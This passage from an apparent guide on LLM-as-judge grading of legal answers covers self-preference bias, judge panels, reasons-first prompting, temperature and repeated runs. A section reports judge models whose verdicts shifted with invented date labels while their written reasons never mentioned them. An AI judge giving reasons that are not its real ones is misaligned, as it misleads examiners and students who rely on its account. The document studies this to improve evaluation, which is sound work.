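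This is good evidence that a raw gap between a judge's scores for itself and for others can be misleading. It's weaker evidence that judges don't favor their own legal answers, because a list of ready-made ingredients contains no phrasing for a judge to recognize and makes no legal claims that could be wrong.

### Hiding the author and changing the family

Chae and colleagues' second experiment shows why a developer should remove the author's name from an answer. They took selections that a judge had scored about equally and showed them again, labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Some of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges scored higher under the "own" label. Compared with the unlabelled scores, the "own" label raised scores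 and the "other" label lowered them.

Removing model names from the answers takes almost no effort, and phrases in which a model introduces itself should be removed too. This won't remove all of the bias. The prompts that Pombal and colleagues printed don't identify the model that wrote the answer, and many of the judges still favored their own answers.

Using a judge from another family does more to limit self-preference. Choosing a different model from the same family isn't enough. On code, GPT-5 passed the failures of GPT-oss-120B, a smaller model from the same company, about 12 times as often as it passed those of unrelated models. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the judge was related to both models: GPT-4-turbo compared GPT-4o, from its own company, with a model trained on answers GPT-4-turbo had written. Pombal and colleagues cite research in which judges favored models trained on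 the judge's own text, so the bias may have helped both models, and we can't tell which it helped more.

Using a judge from a different company than the model being graded may not be enough to avoid self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of family preference in groups of judges, cites a finding that judges favor models that behave like them, not only models from their own family.

Self-preference is mostly not a problem for law teachers, because their students write the answers. It could become one if some students draft their answers with the same model that the teacher uses as a judge. In a benchmark that compares the leading models from every company, every strong judge may come from the same company as one of the models being graded.

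### Panels

The common solution is a panel, in which several judges score each answer and the developer takes the average or the majority verdict. Each judge has only one vote on its own work. Pombal and colleagues tried a panel of five judges from five model families. It was generally at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference. On code, the panel passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models, compared with 20 times for GPT-5 alone. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so the other judges must have missed many of the same errors. The ratio of 20 was therefore probably due in part to errors that are hard for any judge to see.

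This is the main weakness of panels. Averaging 17 law professors worked well for Klein and Hart because the professors' quirks partly cancelled out. If judges make the same mistakes, averaging keeps them. Kohli measures the loss with a formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth, where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors:

Effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

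Kohli's panel of nine judges from seven model families labelled short reasoning tasks, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. On the main set, the correlation between judges (c) was .391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × .391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges would not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

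The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one set of tasks (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on the other two (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). The comparison slightly favours the single judge, because Kohli needed the human labels to identify the best one, which was Qwen3-32B on one set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. A developer without such labels could easily pick a worse judge. But anyone with a few dozen answers graded by lawyers can look for the best judge before paying for a panel of nine.

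Newer and stronger models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was .56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models made the errors more varied but didn't always make the panel more accurate. Six strong judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised this to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three. On a second, harder set, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three strong judges.

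Shared errors also affect statistical tests. If ten judges compare two models on 100 questions, their verdicts should be counted as 100 observations. Counting them as 1,000 makes chance differences look real. Hossain and colleagues found that this mistake made differences falsely appear statistically significant in up to 28% of their comparisons.

### Four judges on Brazilian exams

*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of four models to grade legal answers. The benchmark has 74 questions from recent Brazilian exams for people seeking to become judges, along with the examiners' official rubrics. Twenty-three models answered the questions, some of which required drafting whole civil and criminal judgments. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus each scored every answer from 0 to 10 without seeing which model had written it.

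The four judges ranked the models almost identically. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges give the same ranking and 0 when their rankings show no agreement, was .984. Pires and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges are responding to real differences in quality, which must be partly true. The models' average scores ranged from 1.8 to 7.0, a gap wide enough that any competent grader would rank the best models above the worst.

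But W can't reveal a bias that all four judges share, and using several judges doesn't remove it. If each judge gave two extra points to every answer in a formal style, the ranking would be wrong and W would still be near 1. Judges do share some biases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that judges' ratings of a model's behavior matched the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behavior did not.

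Pires and colleagues acknowledge that "agreement is not the same as correctness" and recommend having human graders check a sample, which they had not done. They had GPT-5.2 write answers while it could see the rubrics, and the judges gave these answers an average of 9.96. This shows that the judges can recognize an answer that follows the rubric, but it doesn't show how they grade a good answer that departs from it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) found that grading models often disagreed with the official examiners on a Polish exam for members of a procurement tribunal.

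Magis-Bench measures self-preference on legal answers indirectly. Pires and colleagues compared the score each judge gave its own answers with the average score the other three judges gave them. The differences ranged from −.29 for Claude 4.5 Opus to +.62 for Gemini 3 Pro, with a mean of +.09. They attribute Gemini's +.62 to general leniency, and the published scores support this, since Gemini 3 Pro was even more generous to Claude 4.5 Opus, at +.68.

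The same scores can be used to correct for each judge's leniency. The table compares how far each judge's scores differed from the other three judges' scores on its own answers and, on average, on the answers of the other 14 models in the top 15.

| Judge | On its own answers | On the other models' answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −.22 | −.57 | +.35 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | −.29 | −.42 | +.12 |
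| Gemini 3 Pro | +.62 | +.60 | +.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +.25 | +.36 | −.11 |

GPT-5.1 was the harshest judge, but it graded its own answers less harshly than any other model's. Its bonus of .35 out of 10 is close to the 4.6 out of 100 that GPT-5 gave itself on the medical rubrics. The bonus may still be chance, because GPT-5.1 was almost as lenient with Kimi K2.5 (−.26) and did not favor the related models GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini. It's also possible that GPT-5.1 scored its own answers correctly and the other three judges scored them too low.

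Leaving out each judge's scores for its own model family can distort a ranking when some judges are more generous than others. With all four judges, Gemini 3 Pro led Claude 4.5 Opus by .51 points. Without the Gemini judges' scores for Gemini and Claude's score for itself, the lead falls to .04, mainly because this removes the two most generous judges' scores for Gemini 3 Pro but keeps their scores for Claude. GPT-5.1, which is related to neither model, put Gemini ahead by .56, which suggests that the original lead was not mainly due to self-preference. A developer who leaves out family scores should first adjust every judge to the same average on answers by unrelated models.

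## Asking for step-by-step reasons before the score

The prompt has to tell the judge model whether to explain its scores and whether to give the explanation first. Hu and colleagues put the explanation first but published no figures on its effect. Other researchers have measured the effect several times, and their results range from a gain of more than ten percentage points to a loss of more than ten.

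### Why the order matters

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. If the model writes an analysis before the score, the score therefore depends on that analysis and not only on the prompt. After writing that an answer never mentions the reasonable period, for example, the model is unlikely to give it full marks.

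When a judge gives its score first, the reasons it writes afterward depend on that score. Suppose a judge gives similar probability to 0 and 2 points and writes 2. Its explanation will then support the 2, and may never mention the case for 0. As a partial remedy, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) suggest in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the judge write a separate explanation for each score it might have given.

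The second item of the loan rubric gives two points for a reason why the friend's promise did or didn't set a repayment date. A score-first prompt for it could look like this:

```
Question: [the client's question]
Rubric item: Gives a reason for its view of the promise
Answer: [the answer]

Give 0 or 2 points for this item. Then explain your decision.
```

The reasons-first version changes only the instruction:

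```
Question: [the client's question]
Rubric item: Gives a reason for its view of the promise
Answer: [the answer]

Explain whether the answer meets this item. Then give 0 or 2 points.
```

If a program will read the judge's reply, the developer can ask for fixed fields (a structured output), with the reason above the score:

```
{
  "item": 2,
  "reason": "Argues that the friend may never sell the flat.",
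  "points": 2
}
```

The model fills in the fields from top to bottom, so swapping the last two would make it give the score before the reasons, even if the prompt tells it to think carefully before scoring.

The order of the score and explanation matters less for the score if the judge is a thinking model, which writes out long reasoning before it starts its reply, so the score follows some reasoning either way. But if the score field comes first, the judge still writes the score before the explanation that a student would read.

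### Thinking judges against non-thinking judges

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested three small Qwen 3 models with thinking switched on and off. The models compared pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public collection that labels the better answer in each pair, and judged every pair in both orders. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. The last column gives the amount of computation relative to the plain prompt.

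| Setup | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code | Average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

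Thinking raised the average by 10.5 points while using less than twice the computing. Nearly all of the gain came from the hard chat questions and from maths and code. On hard chat, thinking changed 22.5% of the verdicts from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. On ordinary chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so thinking helped little there.

The judge did better with a rubric than with thinking on safety, where it has to recognise, for example, a proper refusal of a harmful request. The safety rubrics described what such a refusal contains, which a judge can't necessarily work out by thinking harder. The same is true of many legal standards. The comparison didn't test thinking and a rubric together, though a law teacher would probably use both.

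The figure of 1.8 times as much computing includes reading the prompt, which takes the same amount with or without thinking. For the writing alone, thinking took between 3.6 and 7.3 times as much. Even with thinking, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is worse than tossing a coin. In a smaller test of the largest model, thinking helped in all 23 languages, with gains of 9.7 points in German and 4.8 in simplified Chinese.

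In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language-model judges to reason before scoring, rewarding them when their scores matched known verdicts. Their larger judge reached an F1 score of 75.1% against human verdicts, compared with 68.0% for the same base model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. When they added a reward for reasoning of more than 120 tokens, F1 fell to 71.3%, although the share of matching verdicts stayed at 78.3%.

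### Scoring without reasons

Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o and three smaller models score answers with and without first writing a brief explanation. They compared the results for each model on five sets of questions, using two ways of scoring. In 30 of the 40 comparisons, the model identified the better answer more often without an explanation.

That count depends on how they read the scores. Most developers take the score that the model considers most likely, which is the mode. The alternative is the mean, the probability-weighted average from the test on health questions. On a scale from 1 to 5:

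Mean = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

Suppose a judge scores two legal answers for clarity, with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no explanation | 0 | .05 | .15 | .45 | .35 | 4 | 4.10 |
| B, no explanation | 0 | .10 | .35 | .45 | .10 | 4 | 3.55 |
| A, after an explanation | 0 | 0 | .01 | .96 | .03 | 4 | 4.02 |
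| B, after an explanation | 0 | 0 | .03 | .96 | .01 | 4 | 3.98 |

The mode is 4 in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the two answers. A's mean score is higher by .55 when the model gives no explanation, but by only .04 when it explains before scoring.

Wang and colleagues call this sharpening. Before writing an explanation, the judge might put most of the weight on B being clear and some on it being muddled. An explanation commits it to one line of reasoning. Once it has written that B is well organised, a 4 is almost certain, and the probabilities no longer reflect the possibility that B is muddled. On the nine-point scale Wang and colleagues used, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one.

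The table gives their RewardBench accuracy for single-answer scoring.

| Judge | Mode, with reasons | Mode, without | Mean, with reasons | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Explaining first caused large losses only in the three small models, and only when the mean was the score. For GPT-4o, it made about a point of difference either way, and it helped when the mode was the score. Without the probability of each score, a developer can't calculate the mean from a single run, so the case against asking for reasons first is much weaker.

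Much of the mean's advantage also comes from breaking ties. Without explanations, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those. Breaking ties is useful for ranking two models, but a student gets only one grade, and this experiment doesn't show whether 3.55 is closer than 4 to what a professor would give. Wang and colleagues do cite earlier work in which the mean was also better for scoring summaries and dialogues.

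They tried only one explanation prompt per setting and used judge models from 2024. They also didn't test averaging the scores from several explanations, which might restore some of the lost spread.

The evidence against asking for reasons comes mostly from single-answer scoring, which the Qwen experiment didn't cover, so it conflicts less with the Qwen results than it seems to. When small judges had to choose directly between two answers, as the Qwen models did, explanations usually helped. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was right 74.2% of the time with an explanation and 68.6% without.

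### When longer reasoning is redundant or harmful

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) switched thinking on and off in one judge, QwQ-32B, in 24 paired comparisons and found almost no effect. The judge checked whether an AI agent had called the right software tools, in the right order and with the right inputs. With the correct tool calls in the prompt, thinking improved agreement with a program's scores by an average of .11 points out of 100. Without those calls, the average change was −.03, and no single difference exceeded .3.

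The prompt made more difference. In one test with a different judge, Qwen3-32B, separate instructions for each quality raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. With QwQ-32B and answers from a weaker model, agreement rose by 3.9 points on easy tasks but fell by 0.8 points on hard ones.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen 3 models with and without thinking on three collections of answer pairs. In one test, thinking raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.2% to 87.9% but used about six times as many tokens. The gains were largest relative to cost in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, thinking helped little and sometimes made results worse.

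They illustrate this with individual cases:

- **Thinking helps when the judge has to verify something.** One maths answer miscounted how often 7 divides into the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The non-thinking judge preferred it for its detailed explanation. The thinking judge did the calculation (7 + 1 = 8) and chose the other answer.
- **Thinking is redundant when the error is obvious.** One answer attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. Both judges chose iron.
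- **Thinking hurts when the judge brings in side issues.** On a medical question, the thinking judge criticised the better answer for not explaining why one tuning fork was preferable to another, and chose the worse one.

The last case may be simpler to explain, because the thinking judge also seems to have been wrong about which option was correct, and extra reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

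A "non-thinking" judge may still be asked for reasons. Zhang and colleagues told their non-thinking judges to begin with a short explanation, and Verma and colleagues asked for a one-sentence justification of each score whether thinking was on or off. Both studies therefore compare long reasoning with short reasoning, and don't show that a judge can do without reasons.

### An inference for legal grading

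None of these experiments graded free-text legal answers, so applying them to law is an inference. But checking an answer against a rubric often takes several steps, as in the maths case. To score the third item of the loan rubric, the judge must work out whether the answer treats the flat sale as a repayment date, find the advice it gives, and decide whether the advice fits that view. A judge that writes the score immediately can't work through these steps in writing first. Asking for reasons first should help most with items like this one and with follow-on errors, where the right verdict depends on an earlier part of the answer.

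An item such as "Cites Article 675" is more like the Mars case, and a short reason is probably enough. Long reasoning could do harm if the judge starts criticising the answer for leaving out tax or court fees. Telling the judge to consider only the current item should reduce that risk.

Step-by-step reasoning won't supply legal knowledge that the grading model lacks, as Wendlinger's team found when grading without a sample solution. The rubric therefore still has to state the rule.

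The judge has no list of requirements to work through when it scores clarity and style, so a benchmark with access to the judge's score probabilities could try using the probability-weighted mean score without asking for an explanation. That wouldn't suit a graded exam. Nagl notes that German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, though not to a reason for every point.

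### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A sensible explanation doesn't prove that the model scored the answer for the reasons it gave. One way to test this is to change a factor that shouldn't affect the score, then see whether the score changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, added invented labels to pairs of answers. In one test, the labels dated one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. On 100 pairs of everyday factual explanations, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, but the date never appeared in its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on creative writing, and its reasons never included the date either. The date appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's reasons on the factual explanations, but its choices still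 shifted by 32 points.

A date can matter in law, since an answer from 1950 may rely on a repealed statute. A judge could reasonably prefer the newer answer, but the judge's explanation should then give the date as a reason. The experiment used the score-first layout, with the verdict field above the reason field, so the explanations couldn't have influenced the verdicts. The judges are also older models that mostly don't generate reasoning before replying.

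Thinking seems to make verdicts somewhat steadier. When researchers in the Qwen experiment added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the 4-billion-parameter judge's verdicts were consistent 86.6% of the time without thinking and 91.8% with it. These figures don't show whether the judge's explanations were honest when its verdicts were inconsistent.

Writing reasons first may not be enough, because an irrelevant cue can influence the reasons too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) therefore have the judge first write notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source text. The judge can't change these notes afterwards, and it scores each criterion from them alone. It then adds up the scores to rank the answers. They report that, in tests on 1,000 summaries, this made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to misleading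 labels than the other methods they tried, including ordinary reasoning by criterion. But a label the judge sees while taking notes can still affect what it writes.

Even an accurate reason may not determine the score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) prints the comments on a Thai bar-exam answer that never cited Section 1023/1. One examiner called the section decisive and gave 1 point. Another considered it implicit in the answer and gave 7. GPT-5.4 Pro also noticed the omission but gave 5.5, and nothing in its explanation accounts for the 4.5-point difference from the first examiner. A rubric that gives the section a fixed number of points would have settled how much to deduct for omitting it.

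A second model can at least filter out empty explanations. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) does this with a yes-or-no test. An explanation passes if it names a specific error in the worse answer or a specific strength of the better one, and fails if it says only that one answer is "more complete". An explanation that passes still may not be the reason for the verdict.

### Quoting the passage that earns the points

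Nagl recommends that the judge quote the passage that earns each credit and that a program check whether the passage is in the answer. The closest earlier design Nagl found outside law is RULERS, from *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026). A model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the system reuses that checklist unchanged for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and must cite whatever evidence the rules require for that type of item.

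For the loan rubric, this only takes one more field:

```
{
  "item": 2,
  "quote": "Your friend may never sell the flat",
  "reason": "Gives a reason why the promise set no date.",
  "points": 2
}
```

The program searches the answer for the exact words in the quote field. It should ignore differences in spacing and quotation mark style, or it will reject good quotes. It should also require quotes longer than a word or two, since a quote like "interest" would match almost any answer to this question.

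If the program can't find the quote, Nagl would run the judge again, have it abstain, or send the item to the examiner, but would never deduct points from the student.

A successful match shows only that the quoted words appear in the answer. Suppose a student writes, "Some people believe that a friend owes no interest if the two never agreed on any. They are wrong, and you can charge 6%." A judge could quote "a friend owes no interest if the two never agreed on any" and give two points for correct advice on interest, even though the student states the rule only to reject it. The program would also accept a quotation of the invented Article 1302, because the article appears in the answer. The examiner still has to decide whether the passage means what the judge claims and whether it deserves the points.

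The check can expose points that the judge awarded for a passage that doesn't exist, but it can't reveal a good argument that the judge overlooked, because then there is no quote to check. Nagl suggests asking for a written reason when the judge finds something missing, but an examiner still has to read the script to find out whether it really is missing.

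## Temperature zero and repeated runs

A judge model may give the same legal answer different grades on different runs, because chance affects which words the model writes. Developers often set the temperature to zero to prevent this, as Hu and colleagues did.

### How temperature changes a score

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible next token a number called a logit. The software converts these numbers into probabilities and then draws one token at random. With temperature T and logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of token i is:

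pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T))

Dividing by a T below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, so the likeliest token becomes even likelier.

Suppose a judge has analysed how clearly a letter to a client is written and is about to score it 3 or 4. The logit is 1.6 for 3 and 2.0 for 4, and every other token is too unlikely to matter. At a temperature of 1, the probability of a 4 is exp(2.0) / (exp(1.6) + exp(2.0)), or .60. At .5, the logits double to 3.2 and 4.0, and the probability rises to .69.

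| Temperature | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Chance that two runs give different scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .40 | .60 | 48% |
| .5 | .31 | .69 | 43% |
| .1 | .02 | .98 | 4% |

At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely token instead. In theory, the judge then gives this letter a 4 every time.

Repeatable scores are useful in an exam, since two students who hand in the same answer should get the same grade. They also help a benchmark, because chance in the scoring can't put one system ahead of another when their answers are equally good. But a score at temperature zero doesn't show whether another score was almost as likely.

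If the judge writes its reasons before the score, temperature affects both. At zero, the judge follows a single line of reasoning, and the score it reaches isn't necessarily the one it would give most often over many runs at a higher temperature.

### Why zero doesn't guarantee the same output

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when the computer adds it to such a large number. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model's logits come from a huge number of additions.

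Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation in output mainly to batching. A provider's server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. Rounding errors are the same whenever a computer repeats the same additions in the same order, but the software changes the order with the batch size. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the logits for a student's script.

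These changes are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between .2 and .8. If a 3 and a 4 are almost equally likely, the score could therefore change between runs. A word early in the judge's reasoning could change in the same way, and the rest of the explanation may then differ.

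Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Setting a seed, which fixes the random draws, doesn't solve this problem, because the variation comes from the logits. Thinking Machines Lab solved it by rewriting the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version of this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A law faculty could use the software with an open model on its own computers, but not with a model available only through a provider.

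### Averaging several runs

The alternative is to accept some variation and average it out. Lail and Markham (2026) tested this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used 1,753 general questions from RewardBench 2, each with four answers, one of them known to be the best. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off, wrote a short explanation and scored each answer from 1 to 10. The judge was marked correct on a question if the best answer had the highest average score, and a tie counted as an error.

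| Temperature | One run | Average of eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 77.1% |
| 1 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

With one run, temperature made almost no difference. Eight runs helped at both temperatures, which confirms that the scores still varied at temperature zero.

Averaging repeated runs helped more at temperature 1 than at temperature zero because the runs differed more. For the client's letter, eight runs at temperature 1 might produce five 4s and three 3s, for an average of 3.6. At temperature zero, the scores would nearly all be 4s. Averaging runs at temperature 1 therefore recovers much of the information in the probability-weighted mean without access to the model's probabilities.

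Much of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. At a temperature of 1, the judge tied on 20.4% of questions with one run and 4.5% with eight. If a coin toss had settled each tie correctly half the time, accuracy would have been about 82% with one run and 84% with eight. The true gain is probably a little larger, because some ties must have involved three or four answers or left out the best one. The experiment didn't test whether averaged scores come closer to a human grader's.

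The first few extra runs help most, and weaker models gain more than strong ones. These are the results at a temperature of 1:

| Judge | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

Eight runs of GPT-5.4 cost only five times as much as one, because Lail and Markham requested all eight replies together and paid for the prompt once. Eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini were more accurate than one run of the full model and cost 1.2 times as much. Lail and Markham kept reasoning mode off throughout and note that reasoning may itself reduce the noise, so a judge with reasoning on may gain less from repeated runs.

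For a single grade, the useful figure is the margin of error. If a judge's scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of s, the average of k runs has a standard error of:

SE = s / √k

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models score answers to 29 tasks 50 times each at a temperature of 1. The standard deviation was about .6 on a ten-point scale, so a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. Averaging four runs would halve that to .6, and averaging eight would bring it down to about .4. Averaging over the questions in a benchmark also reduces the noise. With 100 answers per system and one run each, a standard deviation of .6 per score adds a standard error of only .06 to the system's average.

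### Stable verdicts and correct verdicts

Earlier studies appear to disagree about how much temperature matters. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) summarizes work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found similar consistency at temperature zero. They had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on 534 items five times, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%.

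Yagubyan also found that the two OpenAI models were clearly more consistent at a lower temperature when they compared pairs of answers. At a temperature of 1, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the model's own majority verdict on the same pair. At zero, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of these differences may be due to position rather than chance.

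But temperature hardly changed how often GPT-5.4 was right in a single run. Li and colleagues also found that Llama 3.3 70B agreed with their student panel about equally at temperatures of 0.1 and 1 (0.760 and 0.744 on the 0-to-5 scale).

Both findings can hold because a verdict that changes between runs may be wrong in either run. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers as pass or fail. Its verdict never changes on 80 of them, and 72 of those verdicts match a lawyer's. The other 20 answers are borderline, and at a temperature of 1 the judge gives its more likely verdict 60% of the time. The more likely verdict matches the lawyer's on ten of these answers and differs on the other ten.

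At temperature zero, the judge always gives its more likely verdict and agrees with the lawyer on 72 + 10 = 82 answers. At temperature 1, it agrees on an average of 72 + (10 × .6) + (10 × .4), which is also 82. But two runs at 1 will match each other on only about 90 of the 100 answers, so the temperature matters a lot to a student with a borderline script even though overall agreement stays the same. Temperature zero would raise agreement only if the judge's more likely verdict were usually right on borderline answers.

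Norman and colleagues show how much a judge's repeatability and accuracy can differ. They tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, for a total of about 541,000 judgments. They ran all the judges at temperature zero and, where the model allowed it, switched reasoning off or kept it short. For 17 of the judges, they repeated each comparison three to five times, with caching disabled so that the system couldn't return a stored reply.

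The table gives results for five judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is objectively better. The first column of figures gives Krippendorff's alpha between runs, and the second gives Cohen's kappa with the correct verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement with itself | Agreement with the correct verdict | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|
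| Qwen 3 8B | .979 | .289 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .978 | .841 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .974 | .875 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | .933 | .606 | 10.5% |
| Minimax M2.7 | .878 | .715 | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was as consistent across repeated runs as Gemini 3.1 Pro but far less accurate. Minimax M2.7 was the least consistent of the five models but much more accurate than Qwen. Qwen's low accuracy was partly due to a strong position bias, the largest of all 21 judges on MT-Bench. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent across runs if the order of the answers stayed the same.

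The same thing can happen with a mistake of law. If a model judge wrongly treats every private loan as bearing interest, averaging eight of its scores would produce a wrong score with a very small margin of error.

A small spread between runs is weak evidence that a grade is right. Lail and Markham checked whether the spread of a judge's scores could identify its errors. A wrong verdict had a larger spread than a right one about 60% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

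### Models with a fixed temperature

Many recent reasoning models don't let users set the temperature to zero. On Amazon's cloud service, Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only a temperature of 1 or no setting, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says the model's thinking is always on. Kimi's documentation lists the temperature of Kimi K2.6 as fixed. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who tried to set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 got an error because the model supports only 1.

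Some services accept a temperature setting but don't apply it. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature. A developer whose old code still sets it to zero would get no error and might wrongly report that the judge ran at zero.

With some OpenAI models, a developer can regain control of the temperature by turning reasoning off, as Lail and Markham did with GPT-5.4. But the judge then can't reason at length, which makes this a poor choice for items that take several steps to check. It probably makes more sense to keep the reasoning, leave the temperature at its default and run the judge several times. Al Zubaer and colleagues, for example, used three runs.

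Repeated runs can cost more with these models. Kimi K2.6 returns only one reply per request, so eight runs require eight requests, each containing the whole script and rubric.

### When the model changes

Providers replace their models, which is a larger source of variation that temperature does not affect. A new version may grade more harshly or generously, or apply the rubric differently. On the German public-law scripts, GPT-5.1 agreed with the instructor far less than GPT-5 did when both had the sample solution and the rubric. On the Brazilian exams, Gemini 3 Pro scored other models' answers about 0.2 points out of 10 higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. That difference is small for one answer, but it could change the order of two closely matched systems if a developer graded them with different versions.

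If a new version grades German scripts one point more harshly, every student who would have got exactly 4 points fails.

Developers can avoid some changes by using a dated version of a model, such as OpenAI's "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13", instead of a name ending in "latest", which can refer to a different model later. OpenAI has announced that this dated version will shut down on April 1, 2027, and it may not be perfectly stable until then. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, although they didn't measure the effect. Lail and Markham raise the same concern about Microsoft's Azure service.

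Regrading a fixed set of old answers can reveal such a change. Suppose a developer grades the same 50 answers in March and again in June. If each answer's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of .6, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of .6 × √2 / √50, or .12. A drop of half a point would therefore almost certainly mean that the judge had changed.

### A procedure for graders

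1. **Pin the version.** Use a dated model name if there is one. Record it with the date, the full prompt, the temperature and the reasoning setting, and check when the provider plans to shut the model down. Finish an exam or a round of benchmark comparisons with one version.
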